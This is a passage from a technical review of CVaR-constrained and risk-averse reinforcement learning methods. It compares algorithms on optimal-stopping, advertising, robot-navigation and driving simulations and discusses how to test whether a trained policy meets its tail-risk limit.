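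The researchers acknowledge a gap in their convergence proof. The proof assumes that the algorithm samples states at the discounted frequencies used in the theory, which give later steps less weight. An algorithm that follows its policy visits states at different frequencies, and the researchers left a proof for that case to future work.

### The optimal-stopping experiment

The first test is a purchasing problem. The price of an item starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. The buyer either accepts the current price or pays 0.1 to wait, for up to 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95. The aim is to minimise the mean total cost while keeping its CVaR at confidence level 0.95 (α = 0.05) at or below 3.

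The researchers used 500,000 sampled trajectories for training, about 25,000 of which were in the worst 5%. They then evaluated each finished policy on another 10,000. Besides the CVaR algorithms, they tested versions with a chance constraint, which allowed a total of 3 or more with probability at most 5%.

| Training method | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
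| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, ν updated every step | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, ν updated per episode | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

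Every policy trained with the CVaR constraint met the limit, while the two unconstrained policies exceeded it. The constraint raised the mean cost by 70% for the policy gradient method but by only about 20% for the actor-critic methods.

The last row shows that a chance constraint can fail to limit the size of bad outcomes. The chance-constrained policy has a VaR of 2.300, comfortably within its limit, but its CVaR of 4.006 is higher than the unconstrained actor-critic policy's.

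The policy gradient method with the CVaR constraint also lowered CVaR more than necessary, to 2 when the limit was 3. The researchers attribute this to local optimality, and the table supports that explanation. The actor-critic policies meet the same limit at a much lower mean cost, so the policy gradient run missed a better policy.

However, the settings printed in the paper do not match these results. As described, a buyer who accepts or runs out of time pays the larger of the current price and 5, so no total could be below about 3.07 and no policy could meet the limit. If 5 is instead a cap on the price, a buyer who always accepts the opening price pays exactly 1, which beats all seven policies on both mean and CVaR. The table can therefore be used to compare the algorithms in the researchers' own simulator, but it is poor evidence that any of them came close to the best policy.

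### The advertising experiment

The second test used a simulator Adobe had trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. At each of 15 steps, the system receives 31 numbers describing a user and picks one of four classes of advertisement. The reward is the number of clicks, with a discount factor of 0.98. Low totals are the bad outcomes here, so the constraint requires the 5% of users with the lowest totals to average at least 0.12 discounted clicks. The researchers used a million sampled trajectories.

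With the policy gradient method, the CVaR constraint reduced the mean from 0.396 to 0.287 clicks, and the paper reports that the average for the worst 5% rose from 0.037 to 0.126. With the actor-critic method, the constraint reduced the mean from 0.581 to 0.253 clicks, and the reported average for the worst 5% rose from 0 to 0.137. These averages would put both constrained policies just above the target.

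These tail figures are hard to accept as averages over the worst 5% of users. A single click is worth at least 0.75 even at the last step, so a user's total is either zero or at least 0.75. With a mean of 0.287, at most 38% of users can have clicked. The worst 5% must then all have a total of zero, so no policy with such a low mean could reach the target of 0.12. The results clearly show a loss of clicks, but they don't establish that the tail improved.

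Each experiment also used the same simulator to train and evaluate its policies, as the theorem assumes, so the results don't show how the policies would perform after a shift.

### Constraining single steps with a standard algorithm

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* takes a different approach to the same kind of problem. Optimised certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures with the same structure as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

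risk(Z) = minimum over ν of { ν + E[g(Z − ν)] }

Here g determines how much weight to give costs above and below the threshold. Setting g(x) = x⁺/α gives CVaR. The paper's theory covers the whole family and allows a different measure for the reward and for each constraint. Its experiments combine an average reward with a CVaR constraint.

Because the paper applies CVaR to the cost of single steps, fixing ν and λ leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward at each step:

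r + λ (d − ν − (c − ν)⁺/α)

where r is the original reward and c is the step's cost, such as the robot's speed. In the batch algorithm of Chow and colleagues, the penalty depends on the episode's total cost, so it is unknown until the episode ends. Here each step has its own penalty.

The simpler structure also gives a stronger result about the Lagrangian. For a fixed ν, the constraint limits an ordinary average, so the theorem from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* applies if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint at that ν.

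Whether any policy can satisfy the constraint with room to spare depends on ν. The constrained quantity is never below ν, so no policy can do this if ν is d or more. If ν = 0 and costs are never negative, the quantity equals the mean step cost divided by α. With α = 0.1 and d = 15, a policy would then need a mean step cost below 1.5, which is much stricter than the original CVaR limit.

The paper assumes that suitable policies exist throughout some range of thresholds ν that includes the best one. The Lagrangian problem then has the same best value as the original constrained problem, provided that the search over ν is the outermost step and stays within that range. With a neural network, the two values are nearly equal if the network can closely approximate any policy. In practice, nobody knows the range in advance, so the algorithm searches all plausible thresholds from a reasonable starting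 guess. If the assumption fails, the method gives only an approximation. It is an open problem whether the two values are equal without any such assumption.

The paper criticises Chow and colleagues for not showing any meaningful relation between their Lagrangian and the original problem. The criticism is fair in that they did not prove that the two have the same optimal value. But they did show that their method ends at a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem, which is a weaker but still meaningful relation. The newer result doesn't fill the gap either, because it concerns the tail of the cost at each step, not the tail of the total cost over an episode.

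### Training and results with step constraints

The training algorithm has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a standard algorithm trains the policy until it is nearly optimal for the current ν and λ. The outer loop then collects new episodes with this policy and updates ν and λ by one step. Nesting the loops replaces the separate speeds, since the policy settles before λ changes again. The step sizes can stay constant, but every update of λ requires another round of policy training. The researchers acknowledge that this takes more computation than methods based on the mean.

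Their convergence guarantee is also local, and errors in the inner loop limit how close the algorithm gets to its end point. When sampling noise dominates, halving the target error multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by up to 256. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, so a designer would still need to check the particular policy they get.

The experiments used Safety-Gymnasium, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, in the inner loop. The researchers added random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 5% of the action range. In four navigation tasks, they compared their method with PPO trained without any constraint. Each figure is an average over the last ten evaluation episodes:

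| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained policies had no violations in any task. Avoiding violations reduced the robot's reward by almost 90% in Button, but in Push it earned more reward than before. Ten episodes is a small sample, however. A policy that has violations in one episode out of ten would still complete ten in a row without any about a third of the time.

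The navigation tasks are also a weak test of CVaR itself, because each step's cost is either 0 or 1. The CVaR of such a cost is the share of steps with a violation divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 0.1, a CVaR limit of 0.5 therefore allows violations on at most 5% of steps, exactly as a limit of 0.05 on the mean step cost would. Because the baseline was unconstrained, the comparison can't separate the benefit of CVaR from the benefit of a strict limit.

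Speed varies continuously, so the locomotion tasks are a better test. The researchers trained the robots for up to 18 million steps, then recorded the speeds of each finished policy over 100 episodes. The learned threshold ν matched the minimum speed among the fastest α share of steps, as it should if the algorithm has found the VaR. The multiplier settled into oscillating around a steady value, although the researchers had to tune the step sizes of both ν and λ to get this result. The robots trained under the constraint moved forward more cautiously than those trained without it.

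## Estimating the tail when bad episodes are rare

In Chow and colleagues' batch algorithm, a batch of 100 episodes has on average ten tail episodes at α = 0.1 but one at α = 0.01. If the threshold ν is already correct for α = 0.01, about 37% of batches will contain no episode above it, another 37% will contain one, and the rest will contain two or more. In a batch with none, the policy update includes no penalty and depends only on reward. In a batch with one, the update multiplies that episode's excess cost by 1/α = 100, and the penalty applies to every action in the episode, including the harmless ones. The updates are right on average, but any single one can move the policy in a bad direction.

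A standard measure of this noise is the relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. In the simplest case, where every tail episode exceeds the threshold by the same amount, it equals (1 − α)/(αN) for N episodes. With 100 episodes, the typical error is 30% at α = 0.1 and about 100% at α = 0.01. Reducing the error to 30% at α = 0.01 takes 1,100 episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026) prove in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that, under several assumptions, the relative variance of both the CVaR estimate and its gradient grows in proportion to 1/(αN).

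Running more episodes would improve the tail estimate, but it takes a lot of time and compute. The alternatives are to assume a shape for the cost distribution, learn the distribution from individual steps, limit how far a noisy estimate can move the policy, or constrain something easier to estimate than the tail.

### Fitting a Gaussian to future cost

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an early method of the first kind that builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is off-policy, meaning that it stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, even after the policy has changed. One bad episode can therefore contribute to many updates. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO uses only episodes from the current policy.

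WCSAC trains one network to predict the mean m of the future cost from each state and action, and another to predict its variance, the square of the standard deviation s. It then assumes that future cost follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which gives CVaR directly:

CVaR = m + s × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a share α of the area under the curve to its left. The factor multiplying s is about 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. The formula works without any tail episodes because every step helps estimate the mean and the variance.

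The Gaussian formula can be badly wrong when costs are skewed. Suppose 90 out of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other ten have a cost of 35. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 10.5, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 22 at α = 0.1. The true CVaR is 35, so the policy wrongly passes a limit of 25. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. If 98 episodes have a cost of 0 and two have a cost of 100, it gives about 27, but the true CVaR is 20.

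Tangri and Calliess measured how inaccurate a Gaussian estimate of tail risk can be for trained policies. In two simulated robot tasks, the cost limit was typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean cost, respectively. Under a Gaussian distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit would be around one in a billion in the first task and one in ten million in the second. The actual rates were about two million times and 30,000 times higher.

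### Reading CVaR from predicted quantiles

A quantile critic is a network that predicts several quantiles of future cost, such as the levels that 5%, 15% and 25% of outcomes stay below, without assuming that the cost is Gaussian. Training uses an asymmetric penalty. For the 90% quantile, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles at the level that 90% of outcomes stay below.

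The target for each prediction is the cost of the current step plus the discounted quantiles predicted for the next state. The critic can therefore learn before an episode ends, and a high cost gradually raises the predictions for the states that led to it.

CVaR is the average of the highest quantiles that a critic predicts. Suppose the critic predicts ten evenly spaced quantiles: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 70. CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of 30 and 70, which is 50, and CVaR at α = 0.1 is 70.

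A critic with too few quantiles can miss rare bad episodes. In the 98/2 example, ten evenly spaced quantiles have levels of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. All ten are 0, so even a perfectly trained critic gives a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1 instead of 20. With 100 quantiles, two of the top ten are 100 and the other eight are 0, which gives the correct average of 20. An implicit quantile network takes the level as an input instead of using a fixed grid, so an algorithm can compute as many tail quantiles as it needs. A 2023 version of WCSAC used this kind of critic.

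Errors in the predicted quantiles also matter more when α is small. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error across all quantiles. If δ is 2, the bound is about 6 at α = 0.1 and 20 at α = 0.01. Subtracting this bound from the limit during training would protect the constraint against critic errors. They did not do so, because δ depends on the unknown true distribution and their training loss had become small.

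Another problem arises when an algorithm combines predictions from different states. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), note that some methods with these critics approximate the overall risk by averaging the risks of individual states. Suppose half of all episodes start in a room where the cost is always 40, and half in a room where it is always 0. The average of the two rooms' CVaRs is 20, which meets a limit of 25, but the CVaR of all episodes together at α = 0.1 is 40, which exceeds it.

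### Setting the multiplier from real episodes

If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, a multiplier based on its predictions stays too low. Safe Langevin SAC (SL-SAC), the method of Keswani and colleagues, uses the critic to update the policy but sets the multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes. In the 90/10 example with costs of 100, a critic might estimate the CVaR as 20, which would lower the multiplier. The CVaR computed from the recorded episodes is 100, which raises the multiplier.

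However, sorting recent episodes brings back the small-sample problem. The experiments used α = 0.5, which counts half of the recorded episodes as the tail, so they hardly tested the method on rare events.

SL-SAC also adds random noise when it trains the networks that predict reward, to keep them from all settling on the same poor solution. The researchers tried the same noise on the cost critic but left it out because it made training less stable.

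They compared SL-SAC with five off-policy methods, including WCSAC, on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each method had five training seeds, 30 evaluation episodes and a cost limit of 25. SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost in seven tasks, tying with WCSAC at zero in one of them. In the Walker task, its mean cost was 5.10, compared with 29.10 for WCSAC, and its reward was higher. WCSAC had a lower mean cost than SL-SAC in both goal-reaching tasks (6.80 against 10.07 with the car robot and 3.17 against 16.93 with the point robot), but earned about half the reward.

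The results table gives only mean costs, although the method constrains CVaR. The means still allow a partial check, because the CVaR of a non-negative cost can't exceed its mean divided by α. At α = 0.5, a mean of 12.5 or less guarantees a CVaR of at most 25, and SL-SAC meets that condition in seven tasks. At α = 0.1, the same guarantee requires a mean of 2.5 or less, which SL-SAC achieves in only three.

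In a further test on the MetaDrive driving simulator, the limit was 0.1, which allows almost no collisions. SL-SAC had a lower mean cost than the other methods, but none of the methods met the limit. The researchers blame the randomness of the simulated traffic.

### Limiting each change to the policy

A trust-region method limits how far the policy can move in one update. Later constrained versions follow Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm that limits mean cost. In each round, CPO uses episodes from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of nearby policies. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's. The predictions become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the current one, so staying close limits the possible error.

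*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods that apply this approach to CVaR. Trust Region CVaR (TRC) constrains a smooth upper bound on CVaR and had almost no violations in its own tests. CVaR-CPO predicts the distribution of cost with a quantile critic that keeps its quantiles in order by adding a positive amount to each one to get the next. An ordinary quantile critic can predict a 90% quantile below its 80% quantile, which makes the tail average meaningless.

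Both methods are on-policy, so they discard each batch after using it, which is a serious disadvantage when only one episode in a hundred is in the tail. A trust region limits the damage from a misleading batch but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. CPO's guarantee bounds how far one update can exceed the limit, but Tangri and Calliess point out that it doesn't account for errors from estimating costs on a finite batch.

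He and colleagues adapted CVaR-CPO's critic to an off-policy algorithm called VIA. They tested it against six other methods in ten simulated navigation scenarios. VIA reached the goal in 98.3% of runs, compared with 76.0% for CVaR-CPO and 88.0% for WCSAC. Its average cost was 1.52, compared with 3.22 for CVaR-CPO and 1.79 for WCSAC. RCPO, which constrains only the mean, had the lowest average cost, 1.17. The paper doesn't report the CVaR of episode costs.

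VIA's multiplier rule, as printed, compares the limit with the threshold plus the mean cost, which is not the CVaR. In the original 90/10 example, a threshold just above 0 and a mean cost of 10 add up to about 10. With a limit of 25, the rule would therefore lower the multiplier, even though the CVaR is 100.

### Spectral risk and the guarantee of a best policy

Even with better estimates, training may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Kim and colleagues address this with an algorithm for spectral risk measures, a family that includes CVaR. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles, in which worse outcomes have at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR gives equal weight to outcomes in the tail and none to the rest. A designer could instead average the mean and CVaR, which would give the 90/10 policy a score of 55.

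The algorithm approximates the weights with a step function of M levels. The risk then becomes a sum of terms like the one in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with M − 1 thresholds. CVaR needs only two levels and one threshold. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

For any fixed set of thresholds, the constraint is again on an ordinary average, and an inner procedure improves the policy. Choosing the thresholds is harder because a gradient search can get stuck at a poor set. An outer procedure therefore keeps a probability distribution over possible thresholds and gradually shifts probability towards those whose policies earn the most reward within the limit.

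The researchers prove that this converges to an optimal policy in the tabular setting, where there are finitely many states and actions and the policy has a separate entry for each state-action pair. Each state must include the accumulated cost, so that cost can also take only finitely many values. The inner proof also assumes that some policy meets the constraints by a margin and that the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule.

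The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, which the researchers used for continuous robot control. The sampling problem also remains, and training policies for many thresholds requires more computation.

### Using the mean and variance without a Gaussian

Tangri and Calliess return to WCSAC's idea of using only the mean and variance, but they assume the worst about the shape of the distribution. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability that any random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. For costs, the resulting constraint is:

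m + s × √((1 − α)/α) ≤ d

The left side is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have. A policy that meets the constraint therefore satisfies both a CVaR limit and a limit on the probability of exceeding d. The price of this guarantee is a much larger safety factor:

| α | Factor on s, Gaussian | Factor on s, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
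| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

In the earlier example with ten costs of 35, the Cantelli formula gives 3.5 + 3 × 10.5 = 35, which equals the true CVaR because that distribution has the highest CVaR possible for its mean and variance. But for the policy with two costs of 100, the formula gives 44 when the true CVaR is 20, which rules out a policy that meets the limit.

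Canary puts this constraint into a trust-region method. To estimate the variance from single steps, it splits the square of the total cost into one term per step. Without discounting, each term is c² + 2yc, where c is the step's cost and y is the total cost before that step. For costs of 3 and then 4, the terms are 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of the total cost. The method includes y in the state because the terms depend on it.

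The paper shows that the relative variance of this estimate depends on the share of episodes that have any cost, rather than on α. It therefore stays stable for small α if most episodes have some cost, but this advantage disappears if only two in a hundred do.

The proof also assumes that a few extreme episodes do not dominate the variance. Suppose 99% of episodes cost 20 and 1% cost 1,000. Every episode has a nonzero cost, but 37% of batches of 100 contain only episodes that cost 20. Those batches have zero variance, so no formula based on their mean and variance can detect the risk of an episode that costs 1,000.

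The researchers tested Canary on three tasks with 30 seeds each: a four-legged robot with a battery budget (EcoAnt), a robot avoiding hazards (PointGoal) and a four-by-four frozen lake (IcyLake). The goal was to keep the probability of exceeding the cost limit at or below 2%. The baselines included CPO with a direct constraint on that probability, CVaR-CPO, and CPPO, which constrains CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier. The table shows the average probability of exceeding the limit during the second half of training, followed by the share of seeds that kept it at or below 2%.

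| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (100%) | 1.1% (87%) | 1.6% (87%) |
| CPO | 3.0% (0%) | 6.0% (0%) | 4.1% (7%) |
| CPPO | 4.8% (3%) | 4.5% (47%) | 35.4% (0%) |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% (0%) | 1.5% (87%) | 2.0% (53%) |

Canary had the lowest probability in every task, although in PointGoal CVaR-CPO was within 2% for as many seeds as Canary. Canary's caution reduced its reward. It earned 4.0 in PointGoal and 0.67 in IcyLake, while CVaR-CPO earned 6.4 and 0.93.

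The paper doesn't report CVaR, but we can infer something about it from the table. A policy that exceeds the limit in more than 2% of episodes must also have a CVaR above the limit at α = 0.02. CVaR-CPO and CPPO therefore often failed to meet the constraint they were trained on. Canary's probabilities of exceeding the limit were low, but its CVaR could still have been above the limit. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, all of its training runs ended with the Cantelli constraint still violated, so the guarantee did not apply.

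### When caution starves the learner

A risk-averse policy avoids situations that look dangerous. If the critic overestimates the danger, the policy collects little data there and the error may never go away. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a small simulated maze with two paths to the goal.

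The long path always costs 4. The short path earns more reward and usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path's mean cost is 4.7, which meets a limit of 5. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so only the long path meets the CVaR limit. WCSAC found the long path in six of ten training runs. With a guard in 10% of episodes, it found the long path in only three. In the failed runs, the policy took neither path, which the researchers attribute to overestimates of the long path's cost.

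Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), found the long path in ten and eight runs. It trains several cost critics from different starting weights and treats their disagreement as a sign of missing experience. To encourage exploration, it lowers each predicted quantile by a multiple of the disagreement before calculating CVaR. For example, if two critics predict 3 and 9, their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is 3. With a multiple of 2, the optimistic estimate is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0, so the path becomes worth trying. If both critics predict 6, the estimate stays at 6.

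ORAC raises its reward estimates in the same way, then shifts each exploratory action towards higher reward and lower tail cost. It reduces the weight on cost when the optimistic CVaR is below the limit and increases it when that CVaR is above the limit. The shift shrinks to zero during training, and the final policy doesn't use it. In the maze, ORAC also had help from a small reward that the researchers had added in one corner to encourage exploration of the long path.

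They also ran two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds, 100 evaluation episodes per seed and a limit of 10. Unlike the other 2025–2026 papers discussed here, this one reports the CVaR of episode costs:

| Task and α | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Mean cost, WCSAC | Mean cost, ORAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
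| PointGoal1, 0.25 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

All eight mean costs are well within the limit, but four of the eight CVaRs exceed it. Evaluating only the mean would have missed all four failures, so independent tests of the tail, such as Tetteh and Fleming's, are useful. The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are mostly small compared with the variation between seeds, so the evidence for ORAC is stronger in the maze than here.

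The third test used CityLearn, a simulation in which the policy manages a building's energy during occasional power cuts. At α = 0.05, both methods met the CVaR limit of 720 (702.8 for ORAC and 699.7 for WCSAC), and ORAC's reward was about 8% better (−1,299 against −1,418). A version of SAC that constrained only the mean had a much higher reward (−606), but its CVaR of 861.2 exceeded the limit.

### Keeping exploration within the limit

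ORAC is designed to produce a safe final policy, but it doesn't limit the cost incurred during exploration. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) adds such a limit in a method called COX-Q.

Where the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q explores towards higher reward. Where it exceeds the limit, COX-Q looks for a direction that doesn't reduce the predicted reward or increase the predicted cost. It then shortens the step if necessary. For example, if the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and a full step would add 5, COX-Q takes 40% of the step, which brings the predicted cost to 10. It also adjusts the maximum step based on the costs in recent training data.

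COX-Q pools the quantiles from all its cost critics and discards the lowest ones to counter underestimated costs. However, its formal constraint is on mean cost. In navigation tasks, where discarding quantiles could slow learning, COX-Q kept them all and used an upper estimate of CVaR to train the policy and the multiplier.

Experiments compared COX-Q with on-policy and off-policy baselines, including ORAC and the quantile version of WCSAC, on four speed-limited robots and five navigation tasks, using ten seeds. On the robots, COX-Q quickly reached a test cost near zero and mostly kept the cost during training within the limit. It also earned higher rewards than the other off-policy methods on the harder navigation tasks.

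The driving experiment used one seed per method and 2,000 test episodes in each of three scenarios. Collisions and leaving the road counted as failures. The table compares COX-Q with a modified ORAC that used the same critics, and with CAL, which has cautious cost estimates but no optimistic exploration.

| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC variant | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test failures | 193 | 100 | 103 |
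| Overtaking | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test failures | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| Intersection | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test failures | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| T-junction | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

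COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe training events as the ORAC variant, but more than CAL in every scenario. Optimistic exploration therefore still made training less safe, even with the added controls.

The main results include costs and event counts but no CVaR. For driving, the counts allow a rough calculation of CVaR, because a failure has a cost of 10 and a safe episode has a cost of 0. At α = 0.01, the tail is the worst 20 of the 2,000 episodes. By this estimate, COX-Q's CVaR is 10 for overtaking, 7 for the intersection and 10 for the T-junction, at or near the maximum of 10. Its mean cost also exceeded the limit of 0.01, which allows only about two failures in 2,000 episodes.

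In the navigation tasks, COX-Q's exploration rules made little difference. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the early training steps. Costs were rare, so the critics underestimated them early on, and the policies broke the cost limit in both training and testing. In the maze, by contrast, the critic overestimated the cost of the safe path. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than how the agent explores. One remedy they suggest is prioritised experience replay, which trains more often on the stored steps that the critic predicted worst.

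## Testing whether a trained policy meets its tail limit

Training a policy under a CVaR limit doesn't guarantee that the finished policy meets it. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, policies trained under a CVaR limit often exceeded it. To check whether a policy meets its limit, a designer has to run the finished policy and add up the costs.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the policy, so that it no longer learns.
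2. Run complete episodes that played no part in training or in choosing the policy, and add up the costs without discounting.
3. Calculate the average return (total reward), mean cost and CVaR from the same episodes.
4. Calculate an interval for the CVaR, and pass the policy only if the upper end is within the limit.
5. Repeat the training with other random seeds and test each resulting policy separately.

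The test should include return because a robot that stands still may have no violations. Tetteh and Fleming therefore compare the tails of policies that earn similar returns on the same task. Episode length can matter too. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that when a task can end early, a policy may learn to keep its cost low by ending it early.

The policy should also choose actions in the test the same way it will in deployment. Many policies output a range of actions and pick one at random. Tetteh and Fleming always used the average action, so their results don't cover the same policies when they pick actions at random.

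### Why the critic's CVaR is not enough

A quantile critic gives a CVaR during training, but it is for the discounted future cost from one state and action rather than an episode's total cost. If a robot breaks a rule at every tenth step of a 1,000-step episode, the total cost is 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted cost from the start is only about 10, which would be within a limit of 25.

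The critic's prediction is also conditional on the current state, so it leaves out the chance of starting somewhere more dangerous, as in the earlier example of the two rooms.

Finally, the critic's prediction depends on how the policy will act later. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this prediction becomes incorrect once the policy changes. A critic can still be useful for training, but its CVaR can't replace measuring real episode costs.

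### How much 100 episodes can show

Suppose that in a test of 100 episodes, two have a cost of 100 and the rest have none. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20, which is within the limit of 25. If a third episode had also had a cost of 100, the estimate would have been 30, which is over the limit.

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate an interval. It draws 100 episodes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the CVaR. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Here the interval runs from 0 to 50, so the test hasn't shown that the policy meets the limit.

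Even this interval's upper end is too low. If every bad episode costs exactly 100, an exact calculation for two bad episodes in 100 gives a CVaR between about 2 and 70. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) found a similar problem in financial time series, where CVaR is also called expected shortfall. With 500 observations, its 90% intervals contained the true value only 84% to 86% of the time. The bootstrap fails when none of the 100 episodes has a cost, because every draw then gives 0 and the interval has no width.

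Another approach uses the highest possible episode cost, b, to calculate an upper bound. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a bound that was usually tighter than the previous best in their experiments. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give a simpler form. For n episodes and a 5% chance of error, it starts with a margin:

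ε = √(ln(20) / (2n))

The bound assumes that a share ε of all episodes could have the maximum cost without the sample revealing it. If ε is less than α, the upper bound is:

(1 − ε/α) × (sample CVaR at α − ε) + (ε/α) × b

If ε is at least α, the bound is b. With 100 episodes, ε is about 0.12, so at α = 0.1 the test gives no information beyond the maximum cost.

A tighter calculation is possible when no episode has any cost. The test then limits the share of costly episodes to about 3/n with 95% confidence, and the worst case is that each of them has the maximum cost. The table compares the two bounds for a task with a maximum cost of 1,000, such as a 1,000-step episode with a violation at every step:

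| Test episodes, all with no cost | General upper bound on CVaR | Bound from the share of costly episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 387 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 122 | 3 |

Even in this ideal case, bringing the tighter bound down to 25 takes about 1,200 episodes. A designer who can justify a lower maximum cost needs fewer episodes.

CVaR estimates from small samples are also too low on average, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula uses the threshold that gives the lowest result for the recorded episodes, which may not be the right threshold for future ones. For the 90/10 policy, whose true CVaR is 100, the estimate averages about 88 with 100 episodes and 74 with 20.

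Averaging many small-sample estimates does not remove this bias, so it is better to pool the episodes of one frozen policy before calculating CVaR. In one set of experiments, Rigter calculated CVaR from the worst two of 20 episodes, then averaged the results over ten training iterations and five seeds. For an HIV treatment task, he ran 500 episodes per evaluation and averaged the worst ten (α = 0.02).

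### How much a few training seeds can show

Running more episodes gives a better estimate for one policy, but it doesn't show whether the training method would produce another policy as good. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) separately measure the CVaR across runs of a fixed policy and the CVaR across the final results of different training runs.

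Averaging CVaR over seeds can hide an unsafe policy. If three policies have CVaRs of 0, 0 and 60, their average of 20 may meet the limit even though the third policy exceeds it. Tetteh and Fleming therefore call a method safe on a task only if the policy from every seed meets the limit.

Three seeds are still very few. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for estimating a success rate from a small number of trials. When all 50 of its seeds succeed, the 95% interval for the chance that a new seed will succeed is 92.9% to 100%. For three successes out of three, the interval is 44% to 100%. Even with no failures, at least 35 seeds are needed to raise the lower end to 90%.

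Comparing methods can take even more seeds. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals based on few seeds often failed. It recommends at least 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment, which would take 20 to 50 times more computation than usual.

### Standard methods in navigation tasks

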